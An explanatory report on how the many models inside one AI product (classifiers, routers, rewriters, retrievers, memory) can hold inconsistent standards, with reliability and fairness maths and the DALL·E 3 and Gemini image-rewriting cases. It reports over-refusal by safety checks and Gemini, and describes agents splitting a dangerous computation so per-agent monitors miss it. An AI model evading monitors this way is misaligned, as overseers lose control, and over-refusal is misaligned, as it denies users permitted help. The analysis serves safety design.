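# Value consistency across the many models inside one AI product

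## The models inside an AI assistant and the standards written for them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot usually runs several models, though it looks to its user like one. The main model writes the answer the user reads. Others screen the user's message, choose which model should handle it, search for documents, check the answer before it appears and suggest what to ask next. Developers often train these separately from the main model, for much narrower jobs.

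Engineers call such an arrangement a compound AI system. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, represents it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as search modules and tools, and D is the design that connects them. This notation is not used for calculation, but it shows that the product's behaviour depends on all three terms. A developer can therefore change what users get by swapping one component or just changing the connections, without changing the main model.

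In this report, a component is one model or automated stage with its own input and output. A component's behavioural standard is what it is meant to do, refuse, favour or disclose. Sometimes a developer has written this standard down, but often it exists only as a habit learned in training. A product has value consistency when the standards of all its components are compatible.

### One message, from input to memory

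Suppose a user types, "My father is on warfarin and has started taking ginkgo. How much is too much?" (Warfarin is a blood thinner, and ginkgo is a herbal supplement that may add to the risk of bleeding.) The message is invented, and the route described below is a composite. Products arrange its stages in different orders, leave some out, and use simple rules for others. Companies tend to confirm only general details about their own products. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an article about the company's public document on how its models should behave, lists memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around the model.

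The message first goes through an input check, usually a safety classifier, which is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. The classifier takes the message, perhaps with some of the earlier conversation, and outputs a label or score that the product uses to let the message through, block it or redirect it. Developers train it on examples that people or other models have labelled. "How much is too much" looks much like a question about overdose, so a message from a worried son or daughter could get a high score.

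The router then chooses which of several models will answer, based on the message and perhaps the user's settings. Developers usually tune routers to predict which model will answer well enough with the least cost and delay. A short question like this one may well go to a small, fast model, even though it is about a dangerous drug interaction.

If the product searches for sources, a rewriter turns the user's message and some context into a search query, such as "warfarin ginkgo interaction maximum dose". Its training rewards queries that return useful results. This query leaves out the father, which probably doesn't harm the search, but any later stage that sees only the query will have no information about him.

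The retriever takes the query and returns documents. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method. The developer cuts documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever converts the query in the same way and returns the k chunks that score highest on cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is a chunk's. The score is highest when the two point in the same direction. Training teaches the retriever to place texts on the same subject close together. The formula has no term for a page's accuracy or who paid for it, so a supplement shop's page on ginkgo can score as well as a hospital's unless the developer adds another ranking step.

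The main model then receives the message, the developer's instructions, the retrieved passages and anything the product has stored about the user, and it writes the answer. Its training is the most elaborate of all the models'. It is trained first on a huge body of text, then on examples and ratings of good answers, guided by a written policy. The system can also go back for more documents before it gives a final response, as may happen in the pipeline that Chen and colleagues use as their example.

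An output check, usually another safety classifier, labels the main model's answer and can cut it off. In some products, it runs while the main model is still writing. Developers train it on labelled answers rather than labelled questions, so it may classify some borderline content about drug doses differently from the input check.

The user may see a few clickable questions under the finished answer. A suggestion generator reads the conversation and writes these short follow-ups, which its developers have trained or prompted it to make relevant and tempting to click. "What dose of warfarin is dangerous?" is a natural follow-up, but the input check might block it.

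Finally, many products store a summary for later chats. A model reads the conversation and writes a sentence or two that seem likely to matter again. Because the summary must be brief, the model may shorten "user's father takes warfarin" to "user takes warfarin". A month later, the main model may receive that line as a fact about the user.

Some stages that shape an answer are hardly visible to users. According to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long for the model, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. Users may not know that this has happened, or which parts remain available to the model.

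### Fitting together without being identical

A product has value consistency when its components' standards lead it to treat the same matter in compatible ways. The components don't have to behave identically, and they couldn't, because they have different roles. A safety classifier that catches instructions for making a nerve agent has to have learned what such instructions look like, possibly from text that the main model must never write. Both still follow the rule that the product should not supply nerve agent recipes. Similarly, a retriever has to be able to return wartime propaganda to a historian, though the main model shouldn't write propaganda in its own voice.

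A list of differences between components proves little by itself. One way to sort them is to ask whether the developer would defend each difference if users could see it. A developer could easily defend a classifier's familiarity with dangerous text, but would struggle to defend a product that suggests a question about warfarin and then refuses to answer when the user clicks on it.

The input check that blocks the original message is a harder case. If the product's written policy allows questions about drug interactions, the block is an over-refusal, meaning that the product has declined something its own policy permits. The developer might still reply that it deliberately made the classifier strict because a missed overdose does far more harm than a needless refusal. That is a real defence, and users who disagree with it know what they are disagreeing with. But if nobody ever compared the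 classifier's labels with the policy, the over-refusal is an accident, and the developer can't defend it as a deliberate choice.

The test has limits. It applies to the kind of difference, not the exact setting, because a developer could publicly defend a strict screen and still have good reason to hide the threshold from people trying to evade it. It only works on differences somebody has noticed. And because a developer can sincerely defend a bad choice, the test is more useful for distinguishing deliberate differences from accidental ones than for distinguishing right from wrong.

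In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI reserves a level of rules that can vary with "the surface in which the model is served" and with facts about the user, such as age. A fourteen-year-old who gets a more guarded answer than an adult is therefore seeing a difference that OpenAI has already announced. OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 article that it publishes a standard partly so that people can tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. When two components disagree, somebody has to be able to tell whether the disagreement is a bug or a feature too.

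### Where the unwanted differences come from

Different training goals are the most obvious cause of inconsistency. Training rewards a retriever for finding similar text and a classifier for matching its labels. A suggestion generator may be rewarded for clicks, while the main model is rewarded according to ratings of whole answers. Each can score very well on its own measure while the product contradicts itself. Commitments about goals may also cover some components and not others. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec includes a commitment to optimise model responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. It is unclear whether a suggested question counts as a model response, and a component that learns from clicks is the most likely to drift towards increasing time on site.

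Training data can also make the models inconsistent. The people who label examples for a classifier often work from different instructions than the people who rate the main model's answers. If the two groups disagree about where general health information becomes medical advice, the two models will learn different boundaries, and each will be correct by the standard of its own data.

Components that run on every message have to be quick and cheap, so they tend to be small. OpenAI writes that explicit policies can make up for practical limits in a model's intelligence, though it adds that this is becoming less true over time. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, said nearly the opposite in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026. Speaking for himself and not for the company, he said that capable models already understand ordinary moral common sense,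 and that strict rules can make them act worse than their own judgement would. The two claims are compatible if they apply to models of different ability. But then giving every component the same document would not guarantee the same behaviour, and a document that suits a large main model may suit a small classifier badly, because the classifier could need the rules that the large model does better without.

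Carlsmith observed that at a large company many different groups may end up responsible for different aspects of a model's behaviour, and that writing a constitution makes somebody look at the whole at once and notice the tensions. He was talking about a single model. When the search team owns a rewriter and the safety team owns a classifier, people have, if anything, fewer occasions to compare the two. OpenAI likewise describes its Spec as a coordination tool that gives its research, product, safety, policy and legal staff a shared vocabulary.

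Differences in update dates are perhaps the hardest cause of inconsistency to avoid. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, with changes to guidance on teenagers and on false premises. The next revision came on 29 October. If a company last retrained its classifier in June and retrains its main model in November, it is running two editions of its policy, even if both teams did their work perfectly.

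How much weight can this list bear? Most of it is reasoning from how developers build the components. What OpenAI documents is narrower, and concerns models that do have a written standard. In its March 2026 article the company says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and gives four reasons:

- training can lag behind changes to the document;
- training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident;
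- no training covers every situation that real use throws up;
- a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations.

All four causes can affect a component with no public standard, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. But a narrow component is easier to check than a general one. A router that chooses among three models has only three possible outputs, and its owner can count how often it picks each. Which components stray furthest has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the causes alone.

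### What the published standards cover

The best-known standards concern the main model. OpenAI wrote in a March 2026 article that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that the other layers of the system users deal with matter too.

On the most natural reading, the Spec does not cover a component that returns a label or a ranked list. Its definitions describe models trained on conversations in which the model plays one participant, the assistant, and "model behavior" means its behaviour in that role. The opening of the October 2025 edition sounds broader, because OpenAI describes the Spec there as an account of intended behaviour for "the models that power OpenAI's products", and a router or a classifier helps to power a product. OpenAI's usage policies and safety protocols, which include testing and monitoring, are separate from the Spec. The Spec's published test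 prompts are narrower still, since OpenAI currently limits them to text-only interactions.

The Spec describes other components as sources of text for the main model to handle. By default, a tool's output carries no authority, so if a web page returned by the search tool contains an instruction, the main model should treat it as information and not obey it. This rule covers how the main model handles search results, but not which results the retriever should prefer.

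The October 2026 revision reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, still calls it a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. None of the sixteen headings in his commentary is about scope, which suggests, but does not prove, that the scope did not change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the revised text refers to the model as "GPT" where the old one had "the assistant". If anything, this change makes it clearer that the document is about a model.

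Two of the additions do concern the parts around the main model. The first is guidance on context such as past chats and memories, which Mowshowitz sums up as using it to adjust without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. This could help in the warfarin case, since a model that doesn't overgeneralise might check whose prescription it is before relying on the stored line, but it would not stop the faulty line from being stored. The second is a note that GPT should not get round prohibitions by handing the forbidden part of a task to another model, which places the duty on the model that hands the work over.

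Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should be, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with its letter and spirit. That is a strong claim to consistency for the models it covers, but Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and says that some specialised models, which the announcement does not name, don't fully fit it. Anthropic promises to keep evaluating how those models can meet the constitution's core objectives. This is close to the idea of value consistency, in which different standards share a core. Anthropic's safety classifiers have separate written rules.

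Microsoft draws the boundary differently. On 14 September 2026, its AI division opened a six-week consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models. Hennis (2026), a consultant, writes in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code "follows the model, not the product" because its glossary limits it to the MAI family, so Microsoft can host or use other models without applying the code to them. The draft is not yet used for training. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027.

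This scope is wider than OpenAI's in one respect. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), the page that announces the consultation, lists MAI models for transcription, speech, images and coding as well as a reasoning model, and the code applies to the whole family. A transcription model might supply the text that a main model works from, though it is less clear how a rule against resisting shutdown applies to a transcriber. The scope is also narrower in that it covers the supplier's models but not the products that use them. One of the MAI coding models is built into GitHub Copilot, and the code applies to that model but not to the rest of the product. In its transparency note on Copilot for individuals, a different product, Microsoft tells users they can choose between leading AI models. Wherever the options include another company's model, a user can switch to a model the code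 doesn't cover by changing a setting.

There is little outside advice on where to draw these boundaries. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents but have little independent guidance for writing them.

In his Yale talk, Carlsmith argued that a constitution should ideally cover the whole range of models whose behaviour we might care about, including internal-only models, research models and "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply without the usual refusals. Ideally, all use, training and prompting of the system would also be consistent with it. He acknowledged that Claude's constitution does not go that far. His reasons for having a constitution also favour wide coverage. It lets the public see what a company is trying to make its models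 do, and it gives the company one place where conflicts become visible.

A standard could cover every model without requiring each one to obey every line. It could state, for each model, which parts apply, which don't, and why. This would answer two objections to the ideal of covering them all. The first is that a text about honesty and good character gives little guidance on which page a retriever should rank first. The second is that a helpful-only model can't obey the main standard, because it exists to depart from it. The document could list that model as an exception and give the reason, and do the same for the classifier trained on text the main model may not write. Carlsmith's examples were all whole models, and he did not mention routers or rewriters. But his criterion was whether we might be interested in how the model behaves, and the person asking about warfarin has an interest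 in every stage that handled the question.

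## Why sound parts can make an unsound product

A product can fail even if every component has been tested against its own standard and passed. Small failure rates add up across components, and how fast they add up depends on whether the components fail on the same messages. Components that never break their own standards can also combine into a product that breaks the standard for the whole.

### Chains and layers

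In a chain, one failure anywhere spoils the result. The warfarin question depends on a chain: the rewriter has to keep the drug names, the retriever has to find a reliable page and the main model has to read it correctly. Take six such components that each comply with their standards on 99% of messages. If their failures are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all six comply is

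0.99^6 ≈ 0.941

The product then goes wrong on nearly 6% of messages, though each component goes wrong on only 1%.

Without the assumption of independence, simple counting gives the range. Out of 10,000 messages, each component fails on 100. At worst the six sets of 100 don't overlap, so 600 messages go wrong and 94% come out right. At best all six components fail on the same 100 messages, and 99% come out right. For components with failure rates e₁ to eₙ, the general bounds are

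1 − (e₁ + … + eₙ) ≤ P(all comply) ≤ 1 − max(eᵢ)

In layered checks, harm needs every layer to miss. Say an input check and an output check each miss 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But out of 10,000 harmful requests each check misses 500, and if they are the same 500, then 5% get through and the second check has added nothing. If the two sets don't overlap, nothing gets through. With miss rates this low, the bounds are

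0 ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

In both calculations, the figure that assumes independence is near the bottom of the range, which is close to the worst case for the chain but close to the best case for the layers. A developer who multiplies the layers' miss rates together is therefore being optimistic.

Correlation has opposite effects because of the overlap between failures. If A and B are the failures of two components, then

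P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When models work in a chain, an error by any one of them spoils the message, so fewer messages are spoiled if the models' errors overlap. Overlap has the opposite effect when models are layered as checks, because a bad message gets through only if every layer misses it. If two layers have the same miss rate m, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). At a 5% miss rate, a correlation of 0.3 gives about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

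Reliability engineers worked this out long before language models. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, studied a kind of positive dependence in which, roughly, components tend to work or fail together. In lecture slides from the University of Oslo, Huseby and Dahl show that wrongly assuming such components are independent leads people to underestimate the reliability of a chain and overestimate that of a layered arrangement.

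Two safety checks act as layers for harmful messages, which get through only if both checks miss them, but as a chain for harmless messages, which are blocked if either check raises a false alarm. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, the product blocks between 2% and 4% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. A developer would ideally want checks that miss different harmful messages but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

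### How often models fail together

The more layers a product has, the more it matters whether their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as one would alone. Developers rarely publish where their layers fall between those extremes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise points out that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each one helps.

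*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether polling several models helps. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, a figure more relevant to layered checks. If their errors were independent, that would happen on about six questions in a million, even if every model except the best were right only half the time.

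The same pattern appears in code. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 programming problems and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Majority voting among five programs gave less than half the expected gain in reliability.

These were general models answering questions and writing code, not safety classifiers screening messages. A small classifier trained on labelled examples may well have different blind spots from a large main model, and only tests of assembled products can settle how different. The exact formula indicates what to measure:

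P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The developer has to measure the second factor by running the second check on the cases that got past the first, rather than using a 5% miss rate from an ordinary test set. The cases that got past the first check are probably harder than average.

### Fair classifiers that combine unfairly

In all these calculations, something goes wrong inside a component. But research on algorithmic fairness has identified cases where the system fails even though every component meets its standard.

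Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition called individual fairness: people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of each outcome. Formally, let D(u, v) be a number between 0 and 1 for how different persons u and v are with respect to the task, and let p_u and p_v be their chances of a positive decision. A classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

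|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Their running example is a web page with room for one advert. A household-goods advertiser and a job advertiser each decide whether to bid for a user's attention. If the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the job advert appears with probability (1 − p)p′, where p is the probability that the household-goods advertiser bids and p′ is the probability that the job advertiser bids.

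In an example with invented numbers, Alice and Bob are equally qualified for the job, so their distance for the job task is 0. Alice has just had a baby and is much more likely than Bob to buy household goods, so their distance for the household goods task is 0.6.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a household-goods bid | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a job bid | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of seeing the job advert | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

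Both advertisers are fair by their own standards. The household bids differ by 0.6, which the definition allows, and the job bids don't differ at all. Yet Bob is three times as likely as Alice to see the job advert. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks whose distances aren't all 0 or 1, and for any tie-breaking rule, some pair of individually fair classifiers combines unfairly.

The same formula applies to an input check in front of a main model. Blocking one person's phrasing more often than another's may be defensible by the check's own standard. The main model may treat everyone whose messages reach it equally, but a smaller share of the first person's messages gets through.

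Adjusting one component while watching only one overall number can hide the problem. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that bids more for women after noticing that too few see its advert. The overall figure for women recovers, but the extra adverts go to women without young children, because the household advertiser still outbids everyone for new mothers. The job advertiser may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

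The paper also proposes a repair in which the platform first picks one of the two advertisers at random and then runs only that advertiser's classifier. With a fair coin, Alice and Bob would each see the job advert with probability 0.4. However, the slot would stay empty more often, and Bob's chance of seeing any advert would fall from 0.82 to 0.45.

Even a single classifier that satisfies a fairness definition comparing groups can violate it when used twice. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. The groups have equal averages. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, group B's rate rises to 93.75% and group A's only to 87.5%. Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as something of a technicality, since individuals' chances have moved closer together. Because careful design can also build a fair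 system from components that look unfair, they conclude that testing components separately can't safely establish whether a system is fair.

### When fairness does carry over

Dwork and Ilvento give a condition under which fairness is preserved in applications where one acceptance is enough. If the existing system is fair and gives everyone at least a 50% chance of acceptance, a developer can add another fair classifier that also gives everyone at least 50%. Each at least halves the differences in people's chances that come from the other, so the remaining differences add up to no more than the allowed distance.

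Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are a closer comparison to an AI assistant because separate teams often build their components. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) starts with a bookshop that multiplies a book's predicted chance of a click by its predicted rating.

| | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
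| Author | non-white | non-white | white | white |
| Predicted click rate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the books are ranked by either prediction alone, the non-white authors take first and last place and the white authors take the two middle places, which counts as equal exposure. If they are ranked by the product of the two predictions, the white authors take the top two places, because multiplication favours books with two middling scores over books with one high score and one low score.

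Wang and colleagues then prove conditions under which this can't happen. One result concerns a simplified ranking where only being in the top or bottom half matters, so fairness means both groups have the same median score. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of component scores into addition. Means add, though medians generally don't, and in a symmetric distribution the mean equals the median. So if the log scores and their sums are symmetric within each group, equal medians in each component give equal medians in the combined score. Symmetry isn't needed if two components put every pair of items in the same order, because multiplying their positive scores preserves that order, and the combined ranking is as fair as theirs.

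Researchers tested a large production recommender with three components, comparing how accurately it ranked clicked items above unclicked ones when the clicked items came from different groups. The accuracy gap between the groups was 0.155. Correcting one component's scores offline left a gap of between 0.07 and 0.13, while correcting all three reduced it to about 0.022. Even when one method eliminated the gap within every component, the product as a whole still had a gap of about 0.022. The components were mostly correlated with each other, which made it easier for their fairness to carry over to the product.

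Component fixes worked much less well on artificial data in which the two scores pulled in opposite directions for one group. Under one method, correcting only the second component cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.15, but correcting both left it at 0.39. If a component's error was cancelling another component's, the team that fixes it can therefore make the product worse.

### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes a similar argument about the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools. The framework, published in March 2026, has four ingredients:

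- A capability is something a system can do, such as searching a database.
- A rule has the form S → T. Once a system has every capability in the set S, it gains those in T as well.
- The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears.
- F is the set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F.

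Spera's theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Only f is forbidden. A component with only u₁ can't trigger the rule, so its closure is {u₁} and it is safe. A component with only u₂ is safe for the same reason. Together they trigger the rule, so their closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe because it contains f.

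For example, u₁ might stand for reading a user's private files, u₂ for sending messages to strangers, and f for leaking the files. A component that can only read files or only send messages can't leak them.

Safe components can combine into an unsafe system only because a rule can require two capabilities together. If every rule needed only one, any unsafe capability the combined system reached would trace back to a single starting capability, and the component that held it would already have been unsafe alone.

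Spera finds at least one such joint requirement in 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. The same team labelled both datasets with one automated rule, and replications on two further datasets were still pending. An itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking counts as a joint requirement, so the figure does not measure how often such requirements lead to harm.

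### Is the counterexample too simple?

An obvious objection is that Spera chose three capabilities and one rule to produce the desired result. Spera answers that the simplicity is a strength, because it shows that complexity doesn't cause the failure and that better component checks won't remove it. Spera also concedes that the mathematics is not new, since logicians and security researchers have long known of similar effects. The follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the framework is equivalent to a fragment of Datalog, a database query language, and needs no new computational theory. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, credit McCullough with showing earlier, in computer security, that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

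The answer rebuts the objection that the example is too minimal, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe components always make a safe system. But it overstates the limits of component checks. If a company refused to approve any component that reads private files, every combination of approved components would be safe from this leak, though the product couldn't read those files.

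Franco and Gershenson demonstrate this trade-off with a family of senders and a family of receivers. Sender i transmits only the number i, and receiver j runs a dangerous program only if it gets the number j. Each is safe alone, and a pair is unsafe only when the numbers match. An approval list that allowed every safe pair would have to include all the senders and receivers, so it would also allow the matching pairs. Any list of individually approved components must therefore either allow an unsafe pair or exclude a safe one.

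Spera's assumptions limit the theorem more than its size does. Spera assumes that capabilities are all-or-nothing, permanent and freely pooled. But a language model succeeds at a task some of the time, and it usually passes on text, not its abilities. Whether two capabilities can be combined depends on how the developer has connected the components, which Chen and colleagues call D.

The framework also doesn't easily accommodate safety checks. Spera proves that any subset of a safe set is safe, which implies that removing something can never make a safe system dangerous, but removing an assistant's safety classifier can. The theorem therefore applies best to tools and permissions. It doesn't give a failure rate for a product, and it doesn't cover standards about what to favour or disclose unless somebody can express a breach as a forbidden capability.

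The three-capability example is a counterexample to another of the paper's theorems, which is that each added capability brings diminishing returns. Adding u₂ to an empty system gains one capability, but adding it to a system that already has u₁ gains two. The main theorem doesn't depend on diminishing returns, but a guarantee about acquiring capabilities one at a time does. Under that guarantee, always adding the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least about 63% of the best possible total.

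Franco and Gershenson's model is closer to a product made of language models, because its agents keep separate records and communicate by messages. They prove that two agents can carry out a dangerous computation in pieces without either one requesting a dangerous program. Even a perfect monitor on each agent would approve both requests, since each monitor sees only its own agent's half. A monitor that read every agent's records would see both halves, but if the agents come from different companies, each may have its own safeguards, and there may be nobody who can read all the records.

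## Models that rewrite the user's request

The rewriter that handled the warfarin question wrote a search query. Other rewriters expand requests for pictures. In each case the input and output are text, so anyone who can see both can compare them.

### Filling in a short prompt

Image models tend to draw better pictures from long descriptions, but most people type only a few words, so developers have a language model expand the request. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 for a banana, and the language model rewrote the request to specify a ripe, unpeeled one with a glossy texture on a white background.

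A request for a picture of "a doctor" leaves open the doctor's age, sex and race, but the finished picture usually has to show all three. If the rewritten prompt doesn't specify them, the image model determines them. Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" twenty times. A typical rewritten prompt mentioned a tailored suit and an office overlooking the skyline, but none mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The image model supplied those, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

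The best argument for letting a rewriter specify race and gender is that the image model's training data otherwise determines them, so leaving them out isn't neutral. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* adds that a chatbot often has no information about who is asking, so offering a range of people makes it more likely that one picture will suit.

### How OpenAI rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3

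According to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024), OpenAI began inserting words such as "Black" and "female" into DALL·E 2 prompts in July 2022 and hid the additions from users.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, wrote the prompts that went to the image model. GPT-4 added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes. In an early trial, the people in the pictures tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting so that prompts specified a wider variety of people.

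Removing names also involved judgement. In OpenAI's examples, Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" and Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician". Both rewrites follow the rule against naming public figures, but "well-respected" adds an opinion the user hadn't asked for.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what a particular user wanted. Adding "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly man reading in a park changed the background as well as the man. In another example, rewriting added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings.

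OpenAI also scored several set-ups on how well their prompts matched its own idea of good behaviour. Tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second, specially trained rewriter raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but they show that OpenAI knowingly chose a version that met its own standard less well than another it had tested.

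Users could at least check the rewritten prompt, since Willison (2023) found that clicking on an image in ChatGPT revealed it. Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?*, written for developers who used DALL·E 3 through its cloud service, gives the aim as "more diverse and higher-quality images while maintaining intent". Those aims can conflict. The Decoder reported that in a Berkeley experiment with 1,891 participants, automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%. DALL·E 3 was still ahead, but rewriting can evidently make a careful prompt worse, even though it helps with vague ones.

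Whether the rewriter added "diverse" also depended on the prompt's wording. In Baum and Villasenor's tests, it added the word to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". An instruction posted by a user in the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* may explain the difference. It looks like the rewriter's own instruction and allows "diverse" only for groups of more than three people, but OpenAI has not confirmed the text.

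### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. On 21 February users began posting pictures with obvious historical errors. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) described US Founding Fathers shown as people of colour. Ars Technica reported multiracial Nazis and medieval British kings of historically unlikely origins. Users also complained of refusals, and Platformer relayed a report that Gemini seemed to reject every attempt to generate a white man.

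Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, replied the same day. He said Google designed the feature to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. He added that historical subjects had "more nuance" and needed further tuning. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

Google's official explanation came a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests that clearly shouldn't get one. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, wrote that users who specify a type of person or a historical setting "should absolutely get" an accurate picture.

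Raghavan doesn't mention prompt rewriting. He names the image model, Imagen 2, and says that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean retraining a model or editing an instruction. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report that attributed the problem to a "fine-tuning" error, a term that usually means retraining. But OpenAI had used "tuning" for changes to its rewriter's instructions, so the wording doesn't show which component was at fault.

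The claims about hidden rewriting come from outside the company, or from people inside it whom nobody has named:

- Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" into prompts. Its evidence was the similarity to OpenAI's method and a user on X who claimed to have got Gemini to describe its own workings. Chatbots often invent such descriptions.
- Platformer stated as fact that rewriting caused the refusals, whereas Raghavan put them down to excessive caution.
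- The most detailed account is from Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, a polemic against the company's diversity policies that relies on anonymous employees. By this account Gemini passed image requests to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite them, and Google had trained that model on examples produced by yet another model working from a long diversity instruction. "Show me an auto mechanic" came out as several mechanics of specified races.

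Some form of rewriting is the most likely explanation, because OpenAI had already documented the technique and it would produce exactly this kind of picture. It is much less certain that a separate small model did the rewriting. If Solana's sources were right, Gemini's rewriter had learned its own standard from synthetic examples, and Google had not properly checked it against the accuracy that Raghavan said users should get.

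According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a trade fair that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly" and that he hoped to restore images of people within weeks. Google didn't announce their return until late August, when it said in *New in Gemini* that they would come back with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and clear product principles, but didn't explain what had changed in how Gemini turned a user's request into a picture.

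Google's response distinguished the deliberate choice from the accident. Under public scrutiny, the company defended variety in responses to open-ended requests, but it disowned the historical pictures within days.

### One request, three prompts

Suppose a user types, "Draw the delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787." All 39 signers were white men. The rewritten prompts here are invented.

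| Version | Prompt that reaches the image model | What decides who appears |
|---|---|---|
| As typed | The delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787 | The image model's training data |
| Rewritten under a diversity instruction | A Black woman, a South Asian man and a white man in eighteenth-century dress sign the US Constitution in a panelled hall | The diversity instruction |
| Rewritten with a check for historical context | The delegates of 1787, all white men in eighteenth-century dress, sign the US Constitution in a panelled hall | The historical check, which overrides the diversity instruction |

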